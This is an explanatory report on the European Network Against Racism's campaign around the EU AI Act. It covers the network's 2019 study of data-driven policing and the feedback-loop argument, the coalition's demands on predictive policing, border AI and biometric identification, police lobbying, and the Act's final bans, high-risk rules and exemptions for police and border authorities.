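# The European Network Against Racism and the EU AI Act: its campaign and its verdict on the police and border exemptions

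## What is ENAR, and why did an anti-racism network take up AI?

The European Network Against Racism (ENAR) is a Brussels-based network of anti-racist organisations that lobbies the institutions of the European Union. It grew out of the 1997 European Year Against Racism. According to ENAR (2023), more than 600 non-governmental organisations discussed the idea of a network at round tables in 1998, and some 200 representatives then met for a founding conference. ENAR's *Our Members* lists the European Roma Rights Centre and the Forum of European Muslim Youth and Student Organisations. ENAR says it campaigns for better EU anti-racism law and connects grassroots groups with decision-makers, and it counts the Race Equality Directive among the laws it helped shape. That directive forbids discrimination in employment, education, social protection and access to goods and services, but does not list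 policing.

ENAR, a network of more than 140 organisations by its own count, announced in September that an agency of the European Commission had refused its operating grant for 2026–2028 (ENAR, 2026). It is contesting the refusal in court and has warned that it may have to close by the end of 2026. *UE : Cessation du financement d’un réseau antiraciste* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) contains a joint statement about the refusal that 186 organisations made in October.

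### The AI Act in outline

Three institutions make EU law. The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts it. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states' governments, amend the draft and must agree on a single text. They usually do so in closed negotiations called trilogues, in which the Commission also takes part. Police forces and border guards answer mostly to national governments, so ministers in the Council have reason to defend their interests.

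The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI according to what people use it for. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers prohibited practices, nine of them since the amendments of 2026, including social scoring and some predictions that an individual will commit a crime. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications and remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, usually by their faces), are legal, but the companies and authorities behind them have duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. Below that level, the Act mostly requires openness, for instance that a chatbot's users know they are talking to a machine, and most AI carries no special duties. The line between prohibited and high-risk mattered most to ENAR, because a police force can go on using a high-risk system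 once it meets the conditions.

### The 2019 study

ENAR was interested in the subject before the AI Act existed. *Data-driven Policing* (Williams and Kind, 2019), which ENAR published with support from the Open Society Foundations, surveyed the technology that European police forces were adopting. Patrick Williams and Eric Kind drew on existing research, official documents and press reports, interviewed members of an advisory panel, and gathered comments from anti-racist campaigners, but made no new measurements. The panel had thirteen members, most of them from universities and rights groups such as Amnesty International and Liberty. One worked at the AI company DeepMind, and none came from a police force.

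Williams and Kind argue that the technology harms minorities in three ways. Fingerprint scanners, phone extraction and social media monitoring most affect people whom the police already stop more often, even when the tools work well. Face recognition misidentifies black people and other minorities more often, which leads to more wrongful stops. Predictive policing, the use of data to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it, uses records of past ethnic profiling to guide policing today, a process they call "hardwiring".

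The evidence is uneven. For misidentification, they cite *Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. It tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, which is related to matching a face against a watch list but is a different task.

For police stops, Williams and Kind rely largely on a 2016 survey by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). Police had stopped 66% of respondents of Sub-Saharan African background in Austria within the previous five years, and 38% in Finland. Among Roma respondents in Greece, the figure was 47%. Austria's figure is far above the overall share for people of African descent. FRA's *Being Black in the EU* (2018) puts that share at 24% across the twelve countries where the agency interviewed them, and reports that 41% of those stopped called the latest stop racial profiling. Williams and Kind also give a figure of 30%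 for Lithuania, which looks like a mistake because Lithuania is not among the countries that FRA's *Being Black in the EU* (2023) lists for the 2016 interviews.

The 2022 edition of the survey supports the general picture. Police had stopped 12% of respondents in the previous year, about the same as in 2016, but 58% of those stopped called the latest stop racial profiling, up from 44%. FRA cautions that changes in countries and methods make the two surveys hard to compare. The figures are also self-reported, and there is no matching figure for how often police stop the white majority. Williams and Kind give that comparison for England and Wales, where police were more than nine times as likely to stop and search a black person as a white one. That is better evidence of disparity, though the UK has since left the EU.

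### How a forecast can repeat old policing

The argument about hardwiring is the most technical of the three, so an invented example helps to explain it. Suppose a town has two districts, A and B, with equal populations, and people commit 100 offences a month in each. The police have 30 patrols and, out of habit, send 20 to A and 10 to B. Each patrol records two offences a month, so the files show 40 offences in A and 20 in B.

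Software trained on those files will forecast twice as much crime in A. If the police chief divides the patrols in that proportion, A gets 20 again and B gets 10. Next month's files again show 40 and 20, and the forecast looks accurate. This repeats every month, so nobody at the station has any reason to suspect that the two districts are alike.

Williams and Kind go further and describe a "ratchet effect", in which the distortion grows each year. Whether it grows depends on how the police use the forecast. Suppose the chief instead moves five patrols a month to whichever district has more recorded crime:

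| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Recorded in A | Recorded in B | Committed in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| 2 | 25 | 5 | 50 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 100 |

By the third month B has no crime on file.

The example assumes that people offend equally in both districts, that a patrol finds as much in one as in the other, that patrols deter nobody, and that every record comes from a patrol. Sceptics will first dispute equal offending. Williams and Kind assert that minorities offend at similar or lower rates than the majority, but they cite only a 2010 discussion paper on immigration waves, which is weak support for a claim about all of Europe. The argument doesn't need exact equality, though, because if A had somewhat more crime than B, the files would still exaggerate the difference.

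The result depends more on the assumption about where records come from. Victims report many crimes. If their reports add 30 records a month in each district, the first month's totals are 70 and 50. Dividing the patrols in that proportion gives A 17.5 patrols, then 16.25 the month after, and the gap between the districts halves every month until it is negligible. So the loop should be strong for offences that the police discover themselves, like drug possession, and much weaker for burglary, provided that victims in both districts are equally willing to call the police.

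It is easier to explain why this would happen than to find evidence that it has. Williams and Kind write that studies show a 30% rise in arrests in racialised communities (ENAR's term for people whom society treats as a race and disadvantages on that ground). *Data-driven policing is leading to racial profiling* (2019), ENAR's press release for the study, repeats the figure. The source is a single article by B. J. Jefferson in an American geography journal, and Williams and Kind don't say where the rise occurred or over what period. They also acknowledge that no European country keeps a central record of which police forces use predictive tools, or of whether the tools work.

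### The tools ENAR named

Most of ENAR's examples come from the study or from *Data racism*, an ENAR essay by Sarah Chander, then the network's senior advocacy officer. The essay is undated but apparently from 2020.

Amsterdam's Crime Anticipation System most closely resembles the example above. Since 2014 it has forecast burglaries, muggings and assaults within a two-week period, using machine learning on police records and on statistics about residents' ages, incomes and benefits. It colours areas red, orange or yellow, and the police send more officers to the red ones. Victims report many of these crimes, which should weaken the loop. But the income and benefit data mean the software can mark an area partly because its residents are poor.

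London's Metropolitan Police created the Gangs Matrix, a database of suspected gang members, after the 2011 riots. By 2017 it had listed more than 3,800 people, each rated green, amber or red for violence. The police shared these ratings with job centres and housing associations. Drawing on research by Amnesty International, Williams and Kind report that 35% of those listed had never committed a serious offence. They also report that 78% were black, compared with 27% of those responsible for serious youth violence. Elsewhere, their study applies the 78% figure to all "black minority ethnic" people, a wider group, so the gap may be smaller.

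Chander's essay also names the Dutch "top 600 and top 400, also known as Pro-Kid", and describes a system that estimates how likely children under 12 are to become criminals. This conflates two lists and a prediction tool. PILP's *Top400* (2022), a report for the Dutch Public Interest Litigation Project based on more than 4,000 pages of official documents, sets out the history. Amsterdam created the Top600 in 2011 for known offenders in robbery, burglary and serious violence. In 2016 it added the Top400, for people aged 12 to 24 whom officials thought might become similar offenders. Children under 12 were too young for this list. The city used ProKid+, a Dutch police prediction tool, to pick 125 minors for the Top400 that year. The tool was one way onto the list, but by 2021 the city no longer included it among the entry routes.

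The mix-up matters because the city's lists involve much less prediction than the name ProKid suggests. The City of Amsterdam's *Person-centred approach*, an entry in the Dutch algorithm register last changed in September 2025, shows both lists still in use, with the Top400 renamed Safe Alternative. Analysts count arrests, truancy reports and similar records against fixed criteria, and staff can reverse a selection at several stages. The city considers the risks low. It isn't clear that a law on artificial intelligence covers a list that people compile by counting.

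Being on the list can still be unpleasant. PILP found that even being a victim of or witness to a domestic violence incident counted towards selection. One case manager noted that police constantly asked a young man on the list for his ID in the street, and an internal briefing advised staff not to mention ProKid to parents. The benefits are also doubtful. DutchNews.nl (2023) reported on an evaluation by the Dutch justice ministry's research centre under a headline calling the Top600 a flop. The evaluation covered only re-offending, not the scheme's aims of protecting younger relatives and improving people's prospects.

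iBorderCtrl is a different kind of case. It was a project, funded mainly by the Commission, to judge from travellers' faces whether they were telling the truth at the border. The feedback loop has no part in it. Chander's worry is that such software may read some faces less fairly than others, and that the people it would be tried on are migrants, who already have little privacy.

### Bans or better software?

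Chander calls all this "data racism", a term that covers technologies that "either primarily target or disproportionately impact migrants and people of colour". The definition requires neither intent nor error, so a system that works perfectly can qualify. Chander argues that such systems add to existing inequality in housing, work and policing, and that their apparent objectivity makes the discrimination harder to challenge.

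Chander therefore faults companies and governments for answering complaints with fairness research, ethics, staff training and diversity without asking which systems should exist at all. Nani Jansen Reventlow, then director of the Digital Freedom Fund, had distinguished between regulating automated decisions and drawing "red lines" that no system may cross. Chander adopts this distinction and proposes discrimination as one such line. The essay's best precedent is the case of SyRI, a Dutch system for predicting benefit fraud. The authorities used it mainly in low-income areas, and a court found that it breached human rights.

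This was a tougher position than ENAR had taken shortly before. Writing as ENAR's chair a month after the study came out, Taylor (2019), in *Don't assume technology is racially neutral*, asked the European Parliament for safeguards in the coming AI law and did not call for bans. Chander's definition, however, is too broad to serve as a list of things to ban, since it would arguably cover number plate cameras and fingerprint scanners. ENAR and its allies later had to pick out particular uses.

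The opposing view is that bias is a defect that engineers and auditors can measure and correct. In the two districts, dividing recorded offences by the number of patrols gives two per patrol in both places, which removes the false difference. A developer can also compare a face recognition system's error rates between groups and retrain it. The AI Act's duties on high-risk systems rest on much the same idea. Even Williams and Kind saw some use in it, suggesting that oversight bodies audit police databases for ethnic disparities, including in whose records officers choose to search.

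ENAR's answer is partly practical. Such an audit needs data on ethnicity, but Williams and Kind point out that its availability differs across Europe, and FRA complains that comparable equality data are lacking. ENAR's answer is also about causes. In a 2023 speech, summarised in ENAR's *Conference on AI and Human Rights* (2023), the network's digital rights adviser Oyidiya Oji argued that structural racism is the root of the problem with AI and, if so, cleaner data would not remove it.

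That seems right for some of the harms and wrong for others. When a camera mistakes one person for another, better software can at least fix the mistake. It doesn't help the young man whom officers keep asking for ID, because the list he is on may be accurate. The shortage of data is a problem for ENAR as well as its opponents. PILP found no figures on the ethnicity of the people on the Top400, so it had to argue from a map showing that they were concentrated in low-income and migrant neighbourhoods.

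## What did ENAR and its allies ask for, and how far did they get?

The Commission's draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, classed much of the AI that police and border guards use as high-risk, including software that scores how likely a person is to offend. It proposed banning only one police practice, live remote biometric identification in public places, and allowed three exceptions. Between 2022 and the end of 2023, ENAR and its allies tried to get many of the high-risk uses banned. ENAR seldom spoke alone, and other organisations led the drafting of the main statements it signed, so most of the demands are in the coalition's words.

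### Predicting crime

In March 2022, 45 organisations asked Parliament and the governments to prohibit AI that predicts crime or profiles people for the police and the courts. Fair Trials, which campaigns on criminal justice, and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, coordinated the statement. ENAR signed it, as did Human Rights Watch and two associations of European lawyers. Statewatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to prohibit predictive and profiling AI* gives the full text and the list of signatories.

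ENAR and its allies wanted the ban to cover predictions about individuals, groups and places, including a score for one person or a map like the one Amsterdam's police use.

The signatories argued that discrimination in police data is so ingrained that "all such systems will reinforce such outcomes". They also argued that treating people as suspects before they have done anything undermines the presumption of innocence, and that secret or opaque software is hard to challenge in court.

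The evidence doesn't fully support the claim about all systems, since the feedback loop weakens when most records come from victims' calls. The argument from innocence is stronger because it holds even if the data are perfect, but it applies better to predictions about people than to predictions about places. A forecast of burglaries in a street doesn't identify anyone as a suspect, although officers sent there may stop passers-by.

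### AI at the border

The allies set out their migration demands in a December 2022 letter. Amnesty International's *The EU AI Act must protect people on the move* lists ENAR among some 160 signatories and as one of nine organisations that supported the drafting. The main drafters were EDRi, the digital rights group Access Now, the Platform for International Cooperation on Undocumented Migrants (PICUM) and the Refugee Law Lab, a Canadian research group.

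"People on the move" is the coalition's term for migrants, asylum seekers and refugees, whatever their legal status. The signatories wanted to ban four kinds of AI used on them:

- automated risk assessment and profiling, which judges whether a person is likely to break the law or threaten security;
- forecasts of migration, when authorities use them to stop people from reaching or crossing the border;
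- emotion recognition, such as AI "lie detectors", and software that sorts people into categories by their bodily features;
- remote biometric identification at borders and in or around detention centres.

ENAR and its allies argued that profiling judges people on factors outside their control, and that migration forecasts help countries outside the EU block people who may have a right to asylum.

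The demand on forecasting would have been hard to enforce, because it depended on how the authorities used the forecast. The same letter asked for forecasts of migration flows to be classed as high-risk, and therefore legal, when officials use them to plan asylum and reception services. A prediction that 5,000 people will arrive on one stretch of coast next month could serve either purpose. A government could buy the software to plan shelters and then pass the forecast to its coastguard.

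In the letter, the signatories also wanted Article 83 of the draft changed to remove an exemption for AI that formed part of the EU's large-scale IT systems. These systems include Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints; the Schengen Information System, which holds police and border alerts; and ETIAS, which screens visitors who don't need a visa. The signatories called the exemption a double standard, because the protection of people's rights would depend on their migration status. The databases have room for more than 300 million records, and the EU planned to run automated risk profiling on everyone applying for a visa or travel authorisation. The signatories also wanted drones, thermal cameras and mobile fingerprint scanners on the high-risk list, and a public register of the AI that migration authorities use.

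### ENAR and #ProtectNotSurveil

The group behind the letter became #ProtectNotSurveil, a coalition of organisations and researchers. Its organisers said in the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with #ProtectNotSurveil coalition* that EDRi began coordinating campaigners on the AI Act in 2020, and that some of them formed a working group on migration, which was still meeting ad hoc at the end of 2021. Caterina Rodelli of Access Now said they organised more formally partly because policymakers and some digital rights campaigners claimed that migration was not a digital rights issue.

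The coalition launched publicly on 9 February 2023 with a website, according to Access Now's *EU Negotiations On AI Systems Must #ProtectNotSurveil People On The Move*. The group was already at work before then, and Oyidiya Oji says that ENAR joined at the end of 2022. ENAR was a member but not part of the core group, which consisted of EDRi, Access Now, PICUM and Equinox Initiative for Racial Justice. Equinox's director, Sarah Chander, had written ENAR's essay on data racism.

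ENAR made migration a priority in the negotiations because many of its member organisations worked on it, Oji explained in the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Oyidiya Oji from the European Network Against Racism* (spring 2023). ENAR had also held national roundtables on AI with its members in Greece and Croatia, hoping that the participants would form working groups or coalitions. Oji described the roundtables as seeds and did not claim any results yet.

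### What Parliament accepted

In *AI: One step closer to facial recognition ban!*, an undated note on a 5 October debate, ENAR wrote that most members of the European Parliament (MEPs) seemed to favour a ban, while the governments leaned towards allowing more use.

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Its amendments, officially published later (European Parliament, 2024), included a ban on "making risk assessments of natural persons or groups thereof" to predict offences. The ban applied where the prediction relied on profiling, personality traits or past criminal behaviour. MEPs also deleted these systems from the high-risk list.

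| What the campaigners wanted | Parliament's position |
|---|---|
| Ban on predicting crime by individuals and groups | Ban, if the prediction relies on profiling, traits or past crimes |
| Ban on predicting crime by place | No clear ban |
| Ban on live biometric identification in public | Ban, with no exceptions |
| Ban on biometric identification from recordings | Ban, except with a judge's approval in serious criminal cases |
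| Ban on emotion recognition | Ban in policing, border management, workplaces and education |
| Ban on risk profiling of migrants | High-risk only |
| Ban on forecasting used to stop migration | High-risk only |
| High-risk status for AI border surveillance | High-risk, if used to detect or identify people |

Parliament's ban might not have covered software that flags a district because of past burglaries, since such software need not profile anyone. The ban does mention "location", but as a characteristic of a person.

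MEPs also left the status of lie detectors unclear. They banned AI that infers emotions in border management but kept "polygraphs and similar tools" on the high-risk list wherever other laws permit them. A company could have argued that its product fell outside the ban because it detects lies rather than emotions.

Parliament mostly met the migration demand on emotion recognition, partly met the one on biometric identification, and refused to ban profiling or forecasting. Alyna Smith of PICUM was nonetheless proud of the result, telling the European AI & Society Fund that it reflected many of the coalition's demands. Amnesty International, also a coalition member, objected in *European Parliament adopts ban on facial recognition* (2023) that MEPs had failed to ban the profiling, risk assessment and forecasting systems used against migrants. Both are right, because Smith was counting the demands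 that MEPs accepted "to regulate, and in some cases ban" such technology, and many of those were for high-risk status rather than a ban.

The campaign against predictive policing probably influenced the text. The two MEPs who steered the Act through Parliament, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, used the campaign's argument about the presumption of innocence. Fair Trials' *EU Parliament votes for landmark ban on “discriminatory and unjust” predictive policing* quotes them and names ENAR in a coalition of more than 50 organisations. But neither Fair Trials nor the organisers of #ProtectNotSurveil credit ENAR with a particular amendment or vote, and no published account of the campaign separates ENAR's influence from that of its partners.

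### The case for exemptions

The centre-right European People's Party (EPP) wanted to let police use live biometric identification to search for missing people, prevent a terrorist attack, and find criminals wanted under a European arrest warrant. These were close to the exceptions in the Commission's draft. In the debate before the vote, the French MEP Geoffroy Didier accused the other groups of refusing to use AI "to protect children, catch criminals and protect us from terrorism", according to Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying*. His Dutch colleague Jeroen Lenaers called the Commission's version very balanced because its exceptions were targeted.

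Parliament rejected the amendment. It also voted down, by 327 to 233, an EPP passage stating that in extraordinary circumstances the benefits to society, and to children's safety and lives, could outweigh the risks. Tudorache answered that police could still, with a judge's permission, search recordings after a serious crime (Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*).

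That answer doesn't fully address the EPP's point, because searching recordings after an attack cannot prevent it, and a missing child may need help within hours. But a live system has to scan everyone who walks past to find one person. The exception limits why police may switch the cameras on, but not whose faces they scan. Whether that is acceptable depends on how rarely police would use the power and whether a judge could really refuse. The Commission's draft required prior approval from a judge or an independent authority but let police start without it in urgent cases, which are the cases the EPP had in mind.

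Governments negotiated mostly in private, so their reasoning is harder to trace. A 2021 survey gives some idea of what their officials wanted. eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large-scale IT systems, received answers from 20 member states, mostly from interior ministries and police. Statewatch's *Building the infrastructure*, part of an April 2025 report, describes the replies. Officials considered biometric recognition in investigations fairly feasible, and unsupervised live recognition less so. For the EU databases, their first choice was "passenger profiling" in systems such as ETIAS, which is close to what #ProtectNotSurveil wanted to ban.

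Police also wanted to keep their AI systems out of the public register. The argument for secrecy is that criminals who know which tools the police have can learn to avoid them. This is a good reason to withhold how a tool works or whom the police are watching, but a weaker one for hiding that the tool exists, since a public entry need not reveal any current investigation. Governments also had a legal argument for exempting national security, because the EU treaties leave that field to the member states. Campaigners worried that authorities would use the national security label for ordinary police and border work.

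### Police lobbying

Police forces had their own channel into the negotiations. In 2020 the heads of the national units that work with Europol, the EU's police agency, set up the European Clearing Board, which brings together police representatives from the EU and Schengen countries. Its Strategic Group on AI, which France and the Netherlands were leading by 2023, met at least 19 times between the AI Act's proposal and its adoption. The Act was on the agenda at all but one of those meetings, according to documents that Statewatch obtained.

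In March 2022, the same month as the Fair Trials statement, the group was writing a two-page position paper while a Council working party prepared to discuss the articles on policing. A year later, its agenda listed the amendments that mattered most to police, including a proposed ban without exceptions on live biometric identification and a proposed ban on individual risk assessment. An internal document credits the group with triggering "important changes in the Council position", including on remote biometrics and the duty to publish which systems police use.

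Statewatch, which had signed several of the campaign's letters, says it could not verify this claim. The agendas are good evidence that police tried to influence the Council, but they don't show that ministers changed the text as a result. Interior ministries may have wanted the same exemptions anyway. Investigate Europe's *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, which draws on internal documents from the negotiations, reports that France and other states successfully pushed for more freedom for police and border authorities. Secrecy is a better ground for complaint than the advice itself, since police may properly advise their own ministers. The police group's papers came out only through requests for documents, whereas anyone could read what ENAR had signed.

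### Defending Parliament's text

Trilogues began on the evening of Parliament's vote, and the campaigners now had to defend what they had won as well as ask for more. In July 2023, 150 signatories repeated the demands for full bans and told negotiators to reject the Council's blanket exemption for national security. Statewatch's *EU: Civil society calls for rights to be prioritised* reproduces the list of signatories, with ENAR at number 70. ENAR's own summary in *The EU AI Act Must Limit Surveillance* was milder. It asked to "minimise" harmful and discriminatory surveillance and profiling, and did not mention bans.

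The most detailed list of demands came in September, in a statement that EDRi coordinated and 115 organisations and individuals signed. The statement tied most of them to particular articles in Parliament's or the Council's draft. Besides the bans, the signatories wanted police and migration authorities to register their high-risk systems publicly, and they opposed the Council's exceptions to human oversight. They also wanted border areas to count as publicly accessible spaces, so that a ban on biometric identification would cover them. ENAR did not sign the statement, and its name is missing from both Statewatch's *Police AI needs strict limits and controls, warn civil society organisations* and Amnesty International's *EU policymakers* (2023).

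ENAR signed two further letters that autumn, so this was probably not a disagreement. In October, 12 organisations urged Benifei and Tudorache to hold firm, warning that a deal without the main protections would mean two and a half years of work "for nothing". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2023) lists ENAR among the signatories. The second letter, from November, refers readers to the September statement for its full recommendations.

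The November letter went to the Council a week before the trilogue of 6 December. ENAR's *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023) lists 15 signatories, including ENAR, while EDRi's *Civil society statement* (2023) counts 16. The signatories told the Council that it risked "severely under-regulating" AI in policing, migration and national security. They objected to the national security exemption and to secrecy for police and migration authorities, and they called for a full ban on remote biometric identification in public. They did not name profiling and forecasting of migrants, which they had asked the EU to ban a year earlier. Migration comes up mainly in their request to avoid "arbitrary exemptions".

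They also warned that partial bans were "likely to legitimise rather than limit" surveillance. This is plausible where police have not yet used a technology, since a government can present an exception in EU law as approval. But even a partial ban restricts police who already use it. The warning also made compromise awkward for the campaigners, as a partial ban was the most they could expect from the Council.

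On 8 December, with the talks running over schedule, 70 organisations and 34 experts sent negotiators another letter, *Do not trade away our rights!*. It accused governments of trying to keep most forms of predictive policing legal and to preserve AI lie detectors for policing and migration. Amnesty International's *NGOs and experts warn AI Act negotiators* (2023) does not list ENAR among the signatories. The negotiators reached a deal that week after 37 hours of talks, according to Truthout's *EU's AI Act falls short*.

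## What does the Act ban, regulate and exempt for police and border authorities?

The December 2023 deal became Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The AI Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), has amended it since 27 July 2026. The Omnibus did not change the existing bans on police uses of AI or the main exemptions for police and border authorities. But it postponed most duties on their high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, so for now the bans are the part of the Act that matters most to these authorities.

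The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) is the fullest official interpretation of them. It is not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Authorities have been able to act on breaches since August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, written about a year after the bans took effect, reports no enforcement action.

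### Predicting crime

Article 5(1)(d) bans AI that predicts whether a person will commit a criminal offence, if the prediction rests "solely" on profiling that person or on assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. Recital 42, one of the numbered explanations that precede the Act's articles, gives nationality, number of children, level of debt and type of car as examples of characteristics. The recital justifies the ban with the same argument the campaigners had used, that the presumption of innocence requires the authorities to judge people on what they have done.

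The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. The European Commission says that software is illegal if it picks out likely terrorists from their age, nationality, address, car and marital status alone. Software that also weighs other evidence may be legal, but that evidence must be "real, substantial and meaningful", so a police force can't escape the ban by adding one token fact to the profile. How much evidence is enough depends on the case, and no court has yet ruled on the question.

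The ban also exempts AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, when that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. In one of the Commission's examples, police suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because the two have discussed buying weapons on the dark web. Officers may then use AI that combines the suspects' number plate records with crime forecasts for particular places.

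Another of the Commission's examples is harder to reconcile with the presumption of innocence. A judge deciding whether to detain someone before trial may use a risk tool trained on the criminal histories of people in similar cases and on factors such as age group, income and employment. Two people accused of the same offence could get different scores because only one has a job. The judge still has to decide on the facts, but the tool may influence the decision.

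Parliament's version of the ban had also covered predictions based on past crimes. The final ban doesn't mention them, and AI that assesses past criminal behaviour is on the high-risk list instead.

Some of the tools that worried ENAR seem to fall under the ban. Applying a group profile to an individual counts as profiling, so police can't avoid the ban by building a profile of a typical gang member and checking people against it. The Commission also considers a tool likely to be illegal if it scores children's risk of offending from the risk levels of their siblings, friends or parents. Sarah Chander described a similar system, called ProKid, in ENAR's essay.

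The European Commission puts forecasts about places outside the ban because in principle they don't assess any particular person. Its example is software that scores areas of a city for burglary or knife crime so that police know where to send patrols. Amsterdam's Crime Anticipation System does this. But if the software raises someone's score because they live in a high-crime area, it has become person-based, and the ban can apply.

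The ban covers only predictions of criminal offences. This limits its effect on migration control, where the authorities often want to predict other things, such as whether a visitor will overstay. Where overstaying is an administrative offence, predicting it probably falls outside the ban. The national classification isn't decisive, however, because the Court of Justice has its own test for what is criminal.

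Special arrangements in the EU treaties exempt Denmark, and in some cases Ireland, from the Act's ban on crime prediction and its rules on police use of live biometric identification (recitals 40 and 41).

### Emotions, categories and scores

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI that infers people's emotions from biometric data, such as their face or voice, but only in workplaces and education, and with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. A border force may therefore use it on travellers, but not on its own guards or job applicants. Recital 44 justifies the ban by the doubtful science behind the technology and the imbalance of power between employers and staff, or schools and pupils. Both reasons seem to apply at a border too, where an officer can turn a traveller away, but negotiators dropped Parliament's wider ban.

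Article 5(1)(g) bans AI that sorts individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. It covers, for example, software that is supposed to recognise a person's race from their voice. According to the European Commission, the ban does not cover sorting people by skin colour or analysing a crime victim's DNA to find out where they came from. Sorting people by clothing, such as headscarves, also falls outside the ban. Police may still label and filter biometric data that they hold lawfully, for instance to find images of the same victim. Race and skin colour are hard to separate, and a police force that searched footage for dark-skinned men might be liable under discrimination law rather than under this ban.

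The Act also bans social scoring: rating people on their behaviour or character and then treating them badly, either in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, AI may use data collected in refugee camps, including on how well people complied with the rules, to help decide on their resettlement or employment. The Commission considers the data relevant to those decisions and adds that the authorities must follow EU migration law, so that the treatment is justified and proportionate.

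### Live biometric identification

Article 5(1)(h) bans police from using live remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, except when it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- finding victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a terrorist attack that is a real and present or foreseeable threat;
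- locating or identifying a suspect in one of the serious crimes listed in Annex II, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Entering the country irregularly is not on the Annex II list. Recital 33 justifies the exceptions on the ground that an important public interest outweighs the risks in these cases.

Even then, police need a national law that allows the practice, and each government can permit all, some or none of the three purposes. Before each use, police need approval from a judge or an independent administrative authority. In an emergency they can start first, but they must request approval within 24 hours and, if refused, stop and delete everything. They must limit the search in time, place and target, assess its effect on fundamental rights and register the system. No one may make a decision that has an adverse legal effect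 on a person based only on a match.

These restrictions apply only to the use of live systems by or for the police, so companies can still sell the technology. Recital 19 also excludes border control areas from the definition of publicly accessible spaces, so the ban probably doesn't cover cameras at a passport checkpoint.

Searching recordings is a high-risk use. Under Article 26(10), police who search them for a particular suspect or convicted person will need approval beforehand or within 48 hours. They won't need approval to initially identify a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the offence, for instance from a still of a robbery.

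### What counts as high-risk

The European Union's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024) lists the high-risk uses. Three of its points concern police and border authorities:

- **Point 1, biometrics:** remote biometric identification, categorising people by sensitive characteristics, and emotion recognition, wherever these are not banned.
- **Point 6, law enforcement:** lie detectors and similar tools, assessing the reliability of evidence, predicting who will become a victim, predicting who will offend when the prediction doesn't rest solely on profiling, and profiling people during an investigation.
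- **Point 7, migration, asylum and border control:** lie detectors and similar tools, assessing the security, health or irregular migration risk that a person poses, helping officials examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits, and detecting or identifying people, except when checking travel documents.

The Act lists automated profiling of travellers, which #ProtectNotSurveil wanted to ban, as a high-risk use under point 7. A developer can declare that a listed system is not high-risk if it only does a minor task, such as sorting incoming documents, but not if it profiles people.

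Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data for bias, keep technical records, and design the system so that a person can oversee and overrule it. A police force that builds its own software has the same duties. For most systems under points 6 and 7, the developer checks its own compliance, with no outside inspector. National data protection authorities, or bodies with similar independence, supervise the systems afterwards.

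The authority using the system must assign trained people to oversee it, keep its logs and monitor how it works. Under Article 27, the authority must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses the system. The assessment describes how and how often the authority will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, what harm it could do to them, who will oversee it, and what happens if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The authority sends the results to the supervisor. It doesn't have to consult the groups concerned or publish the full assessment.

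Under Article 86, someone harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system can demand an explanation of the system's role in it, unless other law restricts that right.

### The exemptions

**National security.** Article 2(3) entirely exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes from the Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the changes marked, shows that the Omnibus left this text unchanged. The exemption depends on the purpose, not the organisation, so it can also cover a company working for an intelligence service. Recital 24 gives the treaty argument that governments had made, and adds that the work has special operational needs.

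The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. According to the same recital, a system built for national security comes under the Act once someone uses it for law enforcement, even temporarily, so a government can't exempt ordinary policing just by calling it national security. But the Act creates no record of exempt systems, so an outsider would struggle to find out that a government had mislabelled one.

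Public authorities must normally record their high-risk systems in a public EU database. Under Article 49(4), systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and national supervisors can read. Recital 131 gives no reason for this. Police had argued during the negotiations that criminals would learn to avoid their tools, but the secure section also omits information that supervisors could have used, including the description of a system's data and logic and the summary of the fundamental rights impact assessment.

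Article 14(5) bars anyone from acting on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt police, migration, border control and asylum authorities if lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate. Recital 73 justifies this only by the "specificities" of these fields, which explains little. A wrong match is at least as serious in a police station as anywhere else. Cost is the likelier reason, but the same recital already limits it by allowing the person operating the system to be one of the two.

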